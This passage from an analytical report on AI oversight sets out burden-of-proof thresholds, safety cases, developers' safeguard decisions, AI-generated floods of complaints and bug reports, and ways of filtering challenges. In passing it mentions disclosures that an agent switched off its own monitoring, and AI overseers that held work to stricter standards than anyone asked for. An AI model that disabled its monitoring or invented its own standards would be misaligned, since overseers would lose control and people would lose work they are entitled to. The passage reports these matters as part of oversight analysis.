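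If an office doesn't set a burden and standard of proof, its overseers will apply their own. In the restaurant experiment, the AI overseers that treated "not proven" as "wrong" were requiring the recommendation to be proven to a very high standard, although nobody had asked them to.

### When to block an item

The right standard depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an item is faulty, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of releasing a faulty item and $C_{\text{FA}}$ the cost of blocking a sound one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the item then costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{FA}}$ on average and releasing it costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, so blocking is cheaper when

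$$p > \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Suppose that in the review office a wrongly blocked item costs \$500 and a missed error costs \$10,000. Holding an item is then worthwhile if its chance of being faulty is above 500/10,500, or 4.8%. Flagged items are faulty 8.3% of the time, so the office should hold each one until somebody clears it. Only 0.11% of unflagged items are faulty, so they should go out unless somebody finds a problem. A flag therefore moves the burden of proof onto the item's author, even though eleven in twelve flagged items are sound.

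| Rule | Sound items blocked | Errors released | Weekly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release everything | 0 | 100 | \$1,000,000 |
| Block everything | 9,900 | 0 | \$4,950,000 |
| Block flagged items | 990 | 10 | \$595,000 |
| Block only items above 4.8% | about 280 | about 26 | about \$400,000 |

The last rule is cheaper than blocking the whole flagged pile because 8.3% is only the pile's average. Some flagged items look terrible and others barely crossed the line. With the check's criterion at zero, an item right on the line is equally typical of faulty and sound work, so its chance of being faulty is still the 1% base rate. Holding it back costs more than it saves. If the check produces a score and not just a flag, the office can estimate $p$ for each item and block only those above 4.8%. (The figures in the last row assume the bell curves of signal detection theory.)

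These costs assume an office that never reviews anything. Blocking a flagged item costs \$458 on average, so a review that reliably settles the question is worth up to \$458. For an unflagged item, which would otherwise be released, a review is worth only about \$11. An hour of a reviewer's time probably costs between these two amounts. The burden of proof therefore matters most for flagged items that nobody has time to review, or that remain unclear after review.

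The formula also explains some familiar legal standards. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the "more likely than not" rule of American civil courts. A court that requires 95% certainty to convict treats a wrongful conviction as 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Kaplow suspects that 50% is popular largely because it is an obvious number to choose.

He also points out that high stakes alone don't justify a different standard, because multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change the threshold. For example, if releasing a faulty urgent security fix and wrongly holding back a good one would each cost \$10,000, the threshold is 50%, and the office should release the fix even if it is flagged.

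### When the right answer is to stop everything

If a missed error costs \$1 million and a wrongful block still costs \$500, the threshold falls to 0.05%. Even the unflagged items are then too risky to release, because releasing one costs \$1,121 on average and blocking it costs \$499. The office should therefore block all 10,000 items, although 9,900 of them are sound. Someone who thinks this policy is too skeptical has to dispute one of these numbers.

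The office could review every item, since a reliable review is now worth almost \$500 per item, but it may not have the staff. It could also improve the check. If the check caught 96 of the 100 errors without raising more false alarms, the unflagged items would be just safe enough to release.

Otherwise the office has to make the harm smaller or reversible. Unflagged items become worth releasing once a missed error costs less than about \$445,000, so a staged release or a quick way to undo mistakes would only have to cut the harm by a little more than half. Releasing flagged items is much harder to justify, because the cost would have to fall below \$5,500. Some harms, such as the publication of a private medical record, can't be undone. If none of these remedies is available, the office should stop.

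Standards this strict are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.05% of unflagged items are faulty, the office would have to examine a random sample of about 6,000 and find none faulty. Until it does, the evidence is inconclusive and the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

Many people who worry about severe risks from AI want developers to bear the burden of proof. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk systems should have to show a regulator that the risk is below an acceptable level. A lack of evidence of danger wouldn't be enough. The regulator would choose which kinds of risk to cover and set the limit for each. In the paper's illustrative list, the limit is 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for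 a sudden economic shock.

The proposal has precedents. American reactor designers must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the *Challenger* disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after launch. Parts had eroded on earlier flights without causing an accident, and Feynman warned that this didn't guarantee the next flight would be safe unless someone fully understood the erosion. AI developers don't fully understand their models either, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a bridge.

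A developer can carry the burden with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe its four parts:

- The objective defines "safe enough". In their example, the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below 1 in 10 million.
- The argument explains why the system meets the objective, for instance because it isn't capable of causing such harm even if it tries.
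- The evidence supports each step of the argument, for instance with test results and reports from outside attackers.
- The scope states when the argument holds. The example leaves room for a year of expected improvements, after which the developer must write a new case.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so an unconvincing argument counts against the developer. Buhl and colleagues give a practical reason for this. Developers have more information, money and expertise than regulators, and they learn about a new model earlier. It is easier for them to explain why the model is safe than for a regulator to find out why it isn't.

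This is a strong argument for making developers bring evidence first. It is a weaker argument for making them lose whenever the evidence is inconclusive, because that should depend on which mistake is worse. The party with the most evidence also has the strongest interest in presenting it favorably, so somebody independent has to read the case. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases create false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence about whether they work, although most practitioners believe they do. (What to do about doubts that remain in a safety case is a matter for the end of an audit.)

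Opponents of requiring proof of safety argue that nobody can currently prove an advanced AI model safe, so the requirement would amount to a ban. If regulators enforced it loosely, they might get thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies can afford to produce, or proof of a narrow property that has little to do with safety. Strict enforcement could also hold back careful developers while careless ones elsewhere went ahead.

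The usual reply is that developers would only have to provide evidence to a stated standard, as drug companies do. That answers the objection only if developers can obtain evidence that meets it. The limits in *Affirmative safety* don't specify whether 1 in 100,000 is per year or over a model's lifetime, which are very different demands. Ordinary testing can't establish either figure for a catastrophe that has never happened. A developer might still meet the standard by showing that its model lacks the necessary abilities, but this becomes harder as models improve, and Buhl and colleagues say that no one yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. For such systems the demand would probably amount to a ban, at least for a time. Its supporters should defend it as one, and with a large enough $C_{\text{miss}}$ they may be right. According to Wasil and colleagues,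 the voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST similarly holds that where risks are unacceptable, development should cease safely until someone can manage them.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

The *precautionary principle*, in its strong form, forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. Approving a new drug may expose patients to deadly side effects, but keeping it off the market may kill people it would have cured. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to be a usable guide only because people notice some risks and overlook others, and they tend to overlook benefits they never enjoyed.

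Defenders of precaution have mostly replied by narrowing the principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), argues for avoiding the worst realistic outcome only when reliable probabilities are missing, the other options could have unacceptable results, and people care relatively little about the gains they would give up. Daniel Steel, another philosopher, requires that no version of the principle recommend a precaution that it also forbids. Sunstein himself accepts a limited principle for catastrophes.

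These replies work for a narrow principle but not for the strong one. Gardiner's last condition is also hard to apply to AI, because people disagree sharply about how much they would lose by waiting.

The blocking threshold avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes by counting the harm from blocking as well as from releasing, but it requires a probability, which often nobody knows precisely. A rough range can be enough. If the review office knows only that the chance of a fault is between 0.01% and 1%, it should release an item when a miss costs \$10,000, because the whole range is below the 4.8% threshold. When a miss costs \$1 million, the threshold of 0.05% falls inside the range, and the office has to find out more, limit the harm or choose a cautious default. The precautionary principle adds much only when the threshold falls inside the range.

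### How the rules change what people submit

People may stop submitting good work if they expect it to be wrongly blocked. Kaplow calls this *chilling*, and he argues that in many settings it should help determine how much proof to demand. The office example has so far left chilling out by assuming that the same 10,000 items arrive whatever the rules are.

His argument depends on what a decision is for. If it is to permit or forbid a future activity, as with a driving license or a new drug, the reasoning is similar to that behind the threshold above. The authority weighs the harm a refusal would prevent against the benefits it would forgo, and must account for the base rate. An examiner should be surer of someone applying to drive hazardous cargo than of someone applying to drive a family car.

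Penalties for past acts work differently, because their main purpose is to influence what people do next. The standard of proof should therefore depend mainly on how many harmful acts the prospect of a penalty deters and how many harmless acts it discourages, rather than on whether the person in court is more likely guilty than not. A court should demand very strong evidence when the harmful acts do little damage and much harmless activity is at risk. Weak evidence is enough when the harm is extreme and easy to deter, and the penalty would discourage hardly anyone innocent.

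Demanding stronger evidence can even increase the number of wrongful penalties. Each innocent person before the court is less likely to be penalized, but people may commit more harmful acts when punishment is rarer, and each harmful act starts an investigation that might accuse the wrong person. Kaplow presents this as a possibility, not the usual result.

Release decisions in AI oversight are a mixture of the two, since authors adapt to the rules they expect. Suppose authors give up on 5% of the office's sound items because they expect to be blocked, and each lost item was worth \$500. Blocking the flagged pile would then cost about \$818,000 a week instead of \$595,000, losing more than half of its advantage over releasing everything. The office's records wouldn't show this loss, because the missing items never arrived.

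The same rule might also make careless authors test their work more thoroughly. Kaplow acknowledges that the figures needed to weigh the two effects are rarely available. An office can at least compare what people submit before and after it changes a rule.

### One standard for every disease

Drug approval is a rare case in which researchers have estimated the harm done both by approving drugs that don't work and by rejecting drugs that do. A trial normally has to be strict enough that a drug that doesn't work has only a 2.5% chance of passing, and it usually has to be large enough that a drug that works has about an 80% chance. Such a trial rejects about 20% of the drugs that work. In the terms used for reviewers, it has a $d'$ of 2.8 and a $c$ of −0.56. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, call the 2.5% and 80% figures somewhat arbitrary and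 say they came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

Montazerhodjat and Lo added up the harm to patients from approving an ineffective drug with side effects and from rejecting an effective one, using American data on how much damage each disease does. They also counted the patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial. They then looked for the trial size and passing mark that minimize the total expected harm.

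The best standard varied widely by disease. According to the published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), trials for pancreatic cancer should let an ineffective drug pass 23.9% to 27.8% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the usual rule allows. For prostate cancer the figure is 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual rule is too lax for that disease. The 2015 version, whose figures differ slightly, gives 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

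People dying of pancreatic cancer have far more to lose from missing a good drug than from taking a useless one. Letting 25% of useless drugs pass an otherwise standard trial would cut the share of good drugs rejected from 20% to less than 2%.

As with the office's flags, the share of approved drugs that are useless depends on the base rate. Under the usual rule, it is about 3% if half of all tested drugs work and 22% if only one in ten does. The best standards also depend on how the researchers weighed side effects against lost treatment, which patients, companies and regulators may weigh differently. But the best standards differ so much between diseases that modest changes in those weights probably wouldn't make one standard right for all of them. An oversight body that holds every kind of AI work to one standard is probably too strict with some of it and too lax with the rest.

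### When a developer cannot rule out a risk

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it hadn't determined that the model needed them. The safeguards included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mostly to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic's policy at the time required such protections if a model reached certain levels of capability, or if the company hadn't yet established that the model was sufficiently far below those levels. Inconclusive evidence was therefore enough to require the protections. The standard was vague, though, because "sufficiently far" is a matter of judgment.

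Anthropic could release Opus 4 with safeguards instead of withholding it or releasing it unprotected. A precaution that costs less than a full block is worth taking at a much lower probability of harm. If the review office had a restriction that cost \$5 per sound item and prevented a \$10,000 error, it would be worth using when the probability of an error was above 0.05%, compared with 4.8% for a block. Anthropic also said that it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so a mistaken decision to apply them would have been partly reversible.

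Anthropic admitted in 2025 that its filters might occasionally affect legitimate requests, and by 2026 this had become a larger problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. This suggests that the earlier filters blocked a lot of harmless biology, but the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the looser ones now miss.

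Ruling risks out has become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It didn't want to rely on that judgment alone, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

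Anthropic's judgments about biology have followed a similar course. Its lower threshold, CB-1, is for models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher, CB-2, is for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biology safeguards unchanged.

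In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the release, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic again combined an uncertain verdict with restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations that want Mythos for beneficial work in those fields must apply. The burden of proof is on the applicant, who knows best how they intend to use the model.

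Anthropic's overall policy has changed too. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and regular reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets rules for the reports and their review by outsiders.

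The reports require Anthropic to present evidence, and outside review makes it harder to do so selectively. But the policy is voluntary, so Anthropic still decides what happens if the evidence is unconvincing. It also sets the standard, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. The revision may well have been an improvement, but a standard that the developer can rewrite is a weaker protection than one set by someone else.

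### Assigning the burden

In general, whoever can get the evidence most easily should bring it first. If that evidence is inconclusive, who loses should depend on how harmful each of the two mistakes would be and on what is already known about the item. The table applies this to some common situations. How much evidence an objector must bring is a separate question.

| Situation | Who brings evidence first | If the evidence is inconclusive | Standard |
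| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low stakes, easy to undo, anyone can check (a draft advertisement) | The objector | Release | Block only if a fault is more likely than not, where both mistakes cost about the same |
| Moderate stakes, no flag (an ordinary item in the office) | The objector | Release | Block if the chance of a fault is above 4.8% |
| Moderate stakes, flagged | The author, who knows the work | Hold | Release if the chance of a fault is below 4.8% |
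| High stakes, but mistakes are quick to detect and undo | The author | Release in stages | Recalculate the threshold with the smaller harm |
| High stakes on both sides (an urgent security fix) | Author and objector, at once | Choose the option that is easier to reverse | About 50% if the two mistakes cost the same |
| Severe and irreversible harm, developer holds the evidence (a model that might help make weapons) | The developer, with a safety case that outsiders review | Withhold, or release only with safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable | A numerical limit for a stated period, set by someone other than the developer |
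| Severe and irreversible harm, a government holds the evidence (secret intelligence about an attacker) | The government, to the developer or a cleared reviewer | Restrict temporarily, with a date for a new decision | The same limit |

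## Deciding which challenges must be answered

A burden of proof settles disputes but doesn't limit the number of them. If an oversight body must answer every challenge, whoever writes the most challenges decides how its staff spend their time, and with AI, challenges take almost no effort to write.

Suppose the review office promises a written answer to anyone who objects to a released item, and each answer takes an hour, which costs \$100. An objector has a model write a plausible complaint about each of the week's 8,920 unflagged items, at five cents apiece, or \$446 in total. The office needs 223 full-time staff to answer them that week, at a cost of \$892,000, and they find at most 10 errors, together worth \$100,000. If the office must also withdraw each item until it has answered, an objector who only wants delay gets it by filing, much as a lawsuit over an environmental review can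 delay a project even if the suit fails.

A complaint can be true and still not justify the work of answering it. A remark that fits any AI output, such as "this may rest on an invented source", does not change an item's chance of being faulty, which stays at 0.11%. If an error costs \$10,000, an hour's work is worthwhile only if that chance is above 1%.

### Complaints to public bodies

The law often obliges government offices to answer whoever writes, so they are a good place to look for this problem. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which a service had received more requests, or more complicated ones, apparently because of AI. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to produce, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who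 attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one in twenty of the 2,288 services they considered met these criteria.

Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In 87% of the cases, people had a model write the text and then submitted it by hand, rather than leaving an agent to use government websites on its own. Some German social courts largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and a few of the letters there ran to more than 4,000 pages.

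Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show that AI caused any of these increases. They selected cases in which somebody had already blamed AI. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time, and some of those figures started rising before ChatGPT existed. The study also can't show how common the problem is, because it didn't measure unaffected services. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many separate officials and news outlets to have made the same mistake. That argument has some weight, but officials with a backlog see the same news coverage as everyone else, and it is convenient for them to blame AI.

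Reports from British and Irish public bodies are consistent with the study and have the same weakness. Newport City Council in Wales describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing" (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). Ireland's Data Protection Commission has seen a similar surge and asks people to send something short (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* adds that British staff are handling the extra work without extra budget.

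The length of submissions may be a bigger part of the problem than their number. 凤凰网's *AI几分钟生成投诉信件，英国公共机构陷入“AI堵塞”核查困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *The Guardian*, cites an association of local government lawyers, which says that most complaints are now ten times as long as they were. The longest was about 200 pages. Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests for information in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak.

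### Bug reports to curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free, widely used data-transfer program with a small team of maintainers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Daniel's week* (May 9, 2025) that the project had received 32 security reports so far that year. Two described real vulnerabilities, and six were AI "slop", plausible nonsense that took far more effort to dismiss than to submit.

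Stenberg tried several filters, according to the software news site LWN. A form that required people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for bugs. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (March 13, 2026) that the slop might have dropped but that it was far too early to judge.

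The reports have since improved enormously. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that slop has been "practically gone" since the spring. AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months, and they are typically accurate. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from ending the rewards and how much from better models. In September an Anthropic researcher using the company's AI scanner reported one of the worst curl flaws in a long time, so a policy of ignoring AI reports would have been a serious mistake.

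But the maintainers are more overloaded than before. On November 5 the same scanner sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, each with a *reproducer*, a small program that triggers the problem.

| The maintainers' verdict | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| A real vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The one completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but only five deserved the urgency of a security report. Stenberg says the quality was high but that the scanner labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

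### Requiring a witness

The most promising remedy is to require challengers to provide specific evidence before anyone has to answer them. For code, this could be a failing test; for a document, a passage in a source that contradicts it; and for a safety claim, a prompt that makes the model do what its developer says it won't. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* how outsiders can dispute curl's verdicts. His guide for reporters asks for a reproducer and a short opening paragraph written by a human. He points out that if reporters don't supply a reproducer, the maintainers have to write one.

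Requiring a witness with each challenge can let an office hear from more people. If checking a witness takes six minutes instead of an hour, it costs \$10, and a challenge is worth checking when the chance that it exposes an error is above 0.1%. The office can then justify checking challenges from people who are wrong 99 times out of 100. If the same people sent only their suspicions, answering each one would cost as much as the errors it could be expected to catch, so the office would gain nothing on average.

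The requirement would also stop many of the objections that AI reviewers invent, but it may not keep the total number of objections low. Stenberg says that writing a reproducer, which used to be the difficult part of reporting a bug, now takes "just a prompt or two". A witness is therefore no longer proof of effort, though it still makes a claim easier to check.

A witness also doesn't show that a fault matters. A model can prove with a perfect reproducer that curl misbehaves under a combination of options that nobody would use. An office therefore needs a second condition, that the fault could change its decision. Curl has been moving in this direction by raising the bar for what counts as even a low-severity vulnerability. Since October 26 it has also asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that others can help assess them. The most serious reports stay private because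 attackers can read public ones too.

### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a witness-based method for comparing models on mathematics too hard for people to grade. An answer counts as correct if no critic can produce a valid witness against it. Checking one disputed step of a long proof is much easier than checking the whole proof.

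A critic can make one of three claims, each with its own kind of witness:

- An incorrectness claim alleges a specific error, and the witness might be a counterexample or a contradiction.
- An ill-posedness claim alleges that the question itself is defective. The critic could show two readings that lead to different answers.
- An obscurity claim alleges that nobody can check the answer with reasonable effort, and the critic must point to the gap, such as a major step with no justification.

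A judge with a limited budget of time then returns one of three verdicts, which are upheld, rejected and unresolved.

The experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model wrote one question, with its own answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The other models could critique the author's answer, and a single upheld critique removed the question. Every model then tried to answer the other seven models' questions, which produced 2,464 question-answer pairs.

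The model that wrote each question either accepted the answer or challenged it. If it challenged the answer, the two models could argue for up to five turns each, and then all the other models voted. A unanimous verdict stood. Otherwise, a human with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science judged the specific claim. If a claim that the answer was incorrect or obscure was upheld, it counted against the answer. The results excluded ill-posed questions and unresolved disputes.

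Human judging took about 90 person-hours, or little more than two minutes per question-answer pair. The resulting ranking of the models agreed well with their scores in three mathematics competitions. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with a model, even GPT-3.5, the ranking hardly changed, with correlations between 0.98 and 1. GPT-3.5 was by far the weakest at answering the questions, so judging a narrow claim seems much easier than producing an answer. This is encouraging for offices whose reviewers know less than the models they check. However, a ranking of eight models can stay about the same despite many wrong verdicts, while a review office has to get individual items right.

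Another reason for caution is that the test covered only mathematics, where a critic can usually point to something definite that shows the error. With a bad policy recommendation, there might be nothing definite to point to, and Marro and colleagues don't claim that the method works in such cases.

An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, because the critics may have missed the error. Marro and colleagues took 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question that no critic had refuted, and had GPT-5.4 check whether both answers could be true. In 160 pairs (4.2%) they couldn't, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Conflicts were concentrated among weak models. Pairs that included a GPT-3.5 answer conflicted 14–18% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for pairs from the strongest models. These figures may understate how many errors were missed, because two answers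 can agree and both be wrong. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's debate experiment, AI critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, a failure that this method can't detect.

When a challenge is unresolved, an office can't discard the item as a benchmark can. It still has to release or hold it, so it applies whatever rule it has for inconclusive evidence.

### Questions that need backing

Some challenges deserve an answer even without supporting evidence. For example, anyone can reasonably ask "Which tests did you run?" The question "How do we know nobody tampered with the tests?" is different, because anyone could ask it about every item forever.

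*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) formalizes this distinction. It divides an argument's premises into three kinds, and the effect of questioning a premise depends on its kind.

| Kind of premise | Before anyone questions it | After someone questions it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary premise | The person making the argument must support it, unless the other side accepts it | The same |
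| Assumption | It holds | The person making the argument must support it |
| Exception | It doesn't apply | It applies only if the challenger supports it |

For example, suppose someone argues that a claim is true because an expert said so. The argument has an ordinary premise that the speaker is an expert in the right field. It also has an assumption that the expert had evidence, and if a critic asks about that evidence, the other side must produce some. The expert's dishonesty would be an exception, so a critic who alleges it must support the allegation. The model also lets each statement have its own standard of proof, so some questions can call for more support than others.

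The model doesn't determine which questions belong in which row. For AI oversight, a sensible test is whether the developer can answer with little effort from information that it alone has. If so, the developer should have to answer whenever someone asks. If answering would take a lot of work and the question applies equally well to every item, the challenger should have to give a reason for asking it about this one.

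A question can move from one row to another as evidence accumulates. A year ago, anyone who asked whether an agent had switched off its own monitoring might fairly have been asked for some sign that it had. After OpenAI's disclosures in October, asking should be enough to require an answer. The developer can answer it from its logs once for a whole system, so answering takes very little work per item.

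### How nuclear regulators admit objections

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a strict admission rule for decades. People who live near a proposed reactor can ask for a hearing on its license, and each of their objections is called a *contention*. Under 10 CFR 2.309, the petitioner has to:

- state the specific issue of law or fact and briefly explain its basis
- show that it is within the scope of the proceeding and material to a finding that the NRC must make
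- give the facts or expert opinions that support it, with references to sources
- show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by citing the disputed parts of the application or by identifying what the law requires and the application leaves out

A panel of administrative judges decides whether to admit each contention. At this stage the petitioner has to support the objection, not prove it. The materiality requirement would have stopped many of the reports that curl received in November, which were true but unimportant.

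The rule was much looser before 1989. Petitioners had to be reasonably specific and give a basis for their contentions, but they didn't need supporting facts or expert opinions. In a 1999 decision about the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the Commission recalled that panels had admitted contentions based on little more than speculation, and that hearings had stalled for months or years as a result. Petitioners could, with little effort, copy contentions from a case about another reactor. Some had no evidence of their own and hoped to find it by cross-examining the applicant's witnesses.

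The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the tighter rule in court. It argued that federal law guaranteed a hearing on any material issue, and that it was unfair to ask petitioners for facts before they had access to the other side's documents. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1990), a federal appeals court upheld the rule because the law gave the NRC wide freedom in running its hearings. But the court left room for later challenges if the NRC applied the rule in a way that entirely shut out a material issue.

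The NRC overhauled its hearings again in 2026, mainly to make them faster. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the NRC's proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), did not materially change what makes a contention admissible but significantly changed the deadlines for filing and ruling on contentions. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the final rule creates three hearing tracks for applications of different complexity, and that hearings now begin as soon as practicable after the judges admit a contention instead of waiting for the NRC's technical review to end. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, writes that the NRC published the final rule on November 3 and expects the evidentiary stage to take about four months, down from nine or more.

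The strict rule made hearings more manageable, but nobody knows how many sound objections it kept out. Judges usually hold no hearing on a contention they reject for lack of support, so there is no verdict to check the rejection against. An AI oversight body would have the same problem unless it investigated a random sample of the challenges it turned away.

### Limits, forms and deposits

Oversight bodies also use simpler filters. Some of the British public bodies in 凤凰网's summary now cap the length of complaints or require a fixed template. A length limit is easy to enforce and saves reading time, but a model can split one 200-page complaint into a hundred short ones. An office that limits length therefore probably has to limit the number of complaints as well.

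STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is experimenting with a limit on submissions per author. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), by its program committee, allows each author up to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, roughly twice as many as previous editions drew. The limit may have prevented an even larger number, but it doesn't restrict how many people can submit. It also depends on knowing who each person is, and curl didn't have that information.

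Standard forms may discourage padding. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in American federal courts, compared complaints that a detector flagged as AI-written with complaints filed before AI writing tools were common. Among freely written complaints, the flagged ones were about 50% denser in legal citations than the earlier ones. Among complaints on the courts' own forms, the flagged ones were slightly less dense. The form may not be the cause, because people who choose a form may differ from people who don't. A form for AI challenges could include fields for the faulty item, the location of the fault, the steps to reproduce it and the harm it could do.

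A refundable deposit is meant to discourage bad challenges. The challenger pays when filing and gets the money back if the challenge succeeds. Economists have suggested charging banks for suspicious-activity reports for a similar reason. A deposit of \$100 would cover the office's cost of answering a bad challenge, but it would deter useful challengers more than people who profit from delay. A volunteer with a 20% chance of being right expects to lose \$80, even though the challenge is worth \$2,000 to the office on average. A competitor who gains \$1,000 from a week's delay will still pay the deposit.

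The office could pay the volunteer a reward for being right. At a 20% chance of success, the volunteer would break even with a reward of \$400 on top of the refund. But curl's bounty attracted people hoping for money, and some of them labeled every report critical.

Instead of depositing money, challengers could stake one of a limited number of challenges. In international cricket, a team has a small number of reviews of the umpire's decisions and loses one only when its challenge turns out to be wrong. An office could let each challenger have a few unanswered challenges at a time, and raise the limit for people whose earlier ones proved correct. Wealth would not affect how many challenges someone could make, although newcomers would start with a lower limit than people with a good record.

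| Filter | What it stops | What still gets through | Whom it may shut out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Witness | Vague or invented faults | Real faults that don't matter | People who can't get the evidence |
| Materiality test | Trivial faults | Serious accusations with no support | People who notice a small sign of a large problem |
| Length limit | The 200-page complaint | A hundred short ones | People with complicated cases |
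| Number limit | One prolific objector | Campaigns and false accounts | Prolific objectors who are usually right |
| Standard form | Padding and unclear requests | False statements in the right boxes | People whose problem fits no box |
| Money deposit | People who expect to lose | Rich objectors who profit from delay | Volunteers and poor people |

### Challengers who are right but have no witness

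The serious objection to all these filters is that they exclude people who are poor, inexpert or merely uneasy, and some of those people are right. On the night before the *Challenger* launch in 1986, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters argued against launching in cold weather. They had seen worrying damage on earlier flights but couldn't show that the seals would fail. They later told the presidential commission investigating the disaster that their managers had in effect asked them to prove the launch unsafe. Under a strict witness rule, the launch would also have gone ahead.

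Challengers often lack evidence because the other side holds it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a case in Idaho in which an automated tool cut the care budgets of people with developmental disabilities without explanation. They got the evidence they needed only by suing and overcoming a copyright claim over part of the assessment. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS began automatically accusing people of unemployment fraud in 2013. When the state later reviewed more than 20,000 of the system's decisions, it found that about 93% were wrong. Many of those wrongly accused could say only that they hadn't committed fraud.

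Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees and other filters deter poorer and less digitally skilled people the most. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the British civic technology charity mySociety, argues that public services already ration access through inconvenience, and that new barriers could restore this rationing without anyone considering whether it is fair. On this view, some of the recent increase in complaints is a success, because people who previously couldn't write a formal complaint now can.

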